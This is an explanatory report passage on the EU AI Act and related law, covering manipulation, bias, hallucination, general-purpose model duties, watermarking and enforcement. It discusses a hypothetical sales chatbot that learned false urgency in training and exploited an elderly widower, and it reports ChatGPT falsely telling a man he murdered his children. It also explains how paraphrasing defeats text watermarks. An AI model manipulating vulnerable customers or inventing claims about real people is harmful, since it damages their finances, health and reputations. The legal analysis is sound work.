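The deceptive technique is easy to prove if the shop's instructions asked for false urgency. It is harder to prove if the shop only rewarded the chatbot for sales and the chatbot learned the technique in training. The shop could then argue that nothing it did was "purposefully" manipulative. *Recital 29* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that a company need not have intended to cause significant harm. That helps the authority, but a company can intend to manipulate people without intending to harm them, and the recital does not fully settle whether the company must have intended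 to manipulate.

The authority must also show that the technique made people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, which is probably the hardest part to prove. Suppose 30 of every 100 customers buy the supplement after talking to this chatbot, and 20 of every 100 buy it after talking to an honest version. If the tricks put nobody off buying, they produced ten of the 30 sales, but nobody can tell whether the widower's purchase was one of them. Since the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of "a group of persons", a randomised test of the two versions could be strong evidence, if the authority can get access to the system to run one.

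Significant harm is easier to show here, because the authority does not have to wait for the widower to have a stroke. If the only harm had been overpaying by €20, the ban would probably not apply, although ordinary consumer law might. The authority could also use the ban on exploiting vulnerability, since the chatbot took advantage of his age. That ban does not explicitly require proof that he would have decided differently.

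The manipulation ban is a poor fit for political persuasion. Recital 29 describes significant harm mainly as harm to health or finances, and a voter who believes a chatbot's false statistic may suffer neither. The Act instead classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk, so they will have to meet extra requirements.

### Bias in high-risk systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Under Article 10, providers of high-risk systems must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Under Article 15, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must also deal with the risk that biased output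 becomes later input. Glickman and Sharot studied one cycle of this kind of feedback loop.

A model can exaggerate a small imbalance in its data, as several of the earlier experiments found, so good data do not guarantee fair results. The phrase "sufficiently representative" also lets providers decide which population to represent. Image generators are not normally high-risk, so Article 10 would not normally apply even to one that draws only male mechanics.

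A general-purpose chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. If an employer turns one into a tool for ranking applicants, the employer can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the company that made the chatbot has to help the employer with documents and technical access, unless the company has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

Testing for racial bias usually requires data on race, which the GDPR normally protects. A new Article 4a, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers and deployers to use such data to find and correct bias if no other data would do. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could use the data this way. The article does not require anyone else to look for bias, and it bars "other parties" from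 accessing the data, which could make independent audits difficult.

The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of it. The University of Washington's hiring experiment suggests that awareness may not help much.

### Hallucination and the right to accurate data

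Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to state that level in the instructions, but it sets no maximum error rate. It also does not cover most of the hallucinations that have caused trouble in court. Tools intended to help judges research the law are high-risk, but tools for lawyers are not. An ordinary chatbot used by a law clerk may also fall outside the category, because its provider may never have intended it for court use.

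The GDPR applies to any system that processes personal data, whatever its risk level. Its accuracy principle requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data about people without delay. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The principle does not cover an invented court case unless the case includes false claims about a real person.

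The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI twice. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date and that blocking it would also hide other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself and was told that he had been convicted of murdering two of his children. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

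Austria's authority passed the first complaint to its Irish counterpart in September 2024, because OpenAI's European office is in Ireland. The Irish authority was still handling it in March 2025. In the Norwegian complaint, noyb named OpenAI's American company and argued that the Irish office did not make the decisions about the product.

By the time of the Norwegian complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story about the man. noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model and asked for its deletion. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model does not store personal data, since its weights hold only statistical relationships between tokens. On that view, people's rights apply to the model's inputs and outputs, and filtering the output could be enough because the model would contain no personal data to delete.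 If noyb is right, a company might have to retrain its model.

Hamburg's argument seems plausible when a model generates a wrong birthday anew each time, because there is no record to correct. It is weaker for facts that a model reliably reproduces from its training text. In both cases, the person named cares about the output, which OpenAI can change with a filter or a web search. But neither helps people who never learn what a chatbot has told others about them.

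### Harmful manipulation and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It names four systemic risks that every signatory with such a model must assess: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Neither hallucination nor ordinary social bias is among the four.

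Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code has to work out how people could use the model for manipulation, test its abilities, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. If the risk is above limits the company set in advance, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

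The signatory chooses its own limits, as an organisation following NIST's profile does, but a regulator reads the signatory's reasoning. Choosing a test is also difficult, because the Google DeepMind study found that counting manipulative techniques is a poor guide.

The size threshold also leaves out models that can persuade well. A common estimate of training effort is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

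6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about a fourteenth of the threshold. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues made this small model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

Signing the code has limited legal value. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that a company is presumed to have complied only if it follows official "harmonised standards". The Commission has not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

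### How provenance marking works and fails

The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, depend largely on provenance marking, which lets people or software recognize content that AI made or altered.

Metadata is information attached to a file. Under the widely used C2PA standard, software adds a record of which tool made the picture and signs it cryptographically, so anyone who checks the signature can detect later changes to the picture or the record. But a screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many platforms remove metadata when users upload a picture.

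A watermark is part of the content itself. In a picture, it is a set of tiny changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing or redrawing the picture with another model may destroy it.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to change which words the model chooses. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the software uses each token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list for the next one, and makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens and calculates:

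z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. With γ at one half, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If it contains 140, z is 5.7, and fewer than one unmarked text in ten million would score that high. If someone rewrites the text and the count falls to 110, z is 1.4, which is too low to prove that the text was marked.

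Short texts are also a problem. A 20-token message with 14 green tokens has the same 70% share, but about 6% of unmarked messages of that length would have at least as many. The method also works less well when only one word is right. After "The capital of France is", a model can't replace "Paris" with a green token without making a mistake.

People can read a visible label without software, but they can also crop it out. Labels may not make a message less persuasive, and they could make unlabelled fakes look more genuine.

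The marks do not show whether content is true, since an accurate diagram made with AI must carry a mark and a real photograph with a false caption need not. The rules apply to open-source generators too, but a user who runs one at home can often remove the watermarking code.

### The Article 50 duties

The European Commission's *Article 50* text requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the rules by the law firm Orrick. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, as reliably as is technically feasible.

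Deployers must label deepfakes visibly. They cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics or health. The text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, not just its spelling, and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Companies can follow a second voluntary code, on marking and labelling, to show that they comply. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of turnover.

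These duties will help most with honest companies. The Act doesn't cover a person who posts a deepfake for private, non-professional reasons. Covert operators, such as those who posed as Americans worried about electricity bills, would defeat their own purpose by adding a label. The provider's hidden mark could still help platforms detect their pictures if the operators used a compliant generator and didn't remove the mark.

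### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most duties for high-risk systems and added two bans.

| Rule | Relevant failure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy principle | Hallucination about people | Applies since 2018 |
| Original Article 5 bans | Manipulation, surveillance | Apply since February 2025 |
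| Duties for general-purpose models | Manipulation | Apply since August 2025 |
| Telling people about chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written text | Manipulation | Apply since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking | Manipulation | Applies since 2 August to new systems and since 2 December to older ones |
| Bans on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | Other misuse | Apply since 2 December 2026 |
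| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Bias, hallucination | Delayed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Bias, hallucination | Delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The new bans divide responsibility for misuse more clearly than the manipulation ban does. A user breaks the law by using a system to make such images. A provider breaks it by offering a system meant to make them, or one that foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers therefore can't just blame their users, but they don't have to prevent every abuse. Similar wording might suit other kinds of misuse, although an illegal image is much easier to recognise than a manipulative conversation.

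The amendments also weakened a duty that could have reduced automation bias. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### Enforcement and criticism

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies for breaking the original bans. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action. It also found that responsibility for enforcing the bans was spread across many bodies. Ireland, for example, planned to divide it among several, including its central bank, workplace regulator and data protection authority.

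Older law has produced more results than the AI Act. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million under the GDPR for building a database of faces from the internet. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, cites Clearview as an example of the face scraping that the AI Act bans. Clearview replied that it has no office or customers in the EU, so the fine may be hard to collect, and a fine under the AI Act could be too.

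The 2026 amendments make enforcement more centralized for the biggest chatbots. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. With that access, it could run the kind of comparison the supplement example requires.

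Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too lenient. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that it overregulates and is too strict on high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. The Commission argues that strict rules are needed because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the system was unfair. Raposo is right that the delay leaves most of the duties unchanged.

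Others can object that the delay leaves people unprotected. According to the amending regulation, technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and starting on time would have raised costs unjustifiably. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

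The regulation also says that the changes do not reduce protection. That claim is doubtful for people who apply for jobs during the extra 16 months, although the GDPR and discrimination law still cover them. Some applicants will wait longer, because a hiring tool that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 can stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, but tools for private employers have no final deadline.
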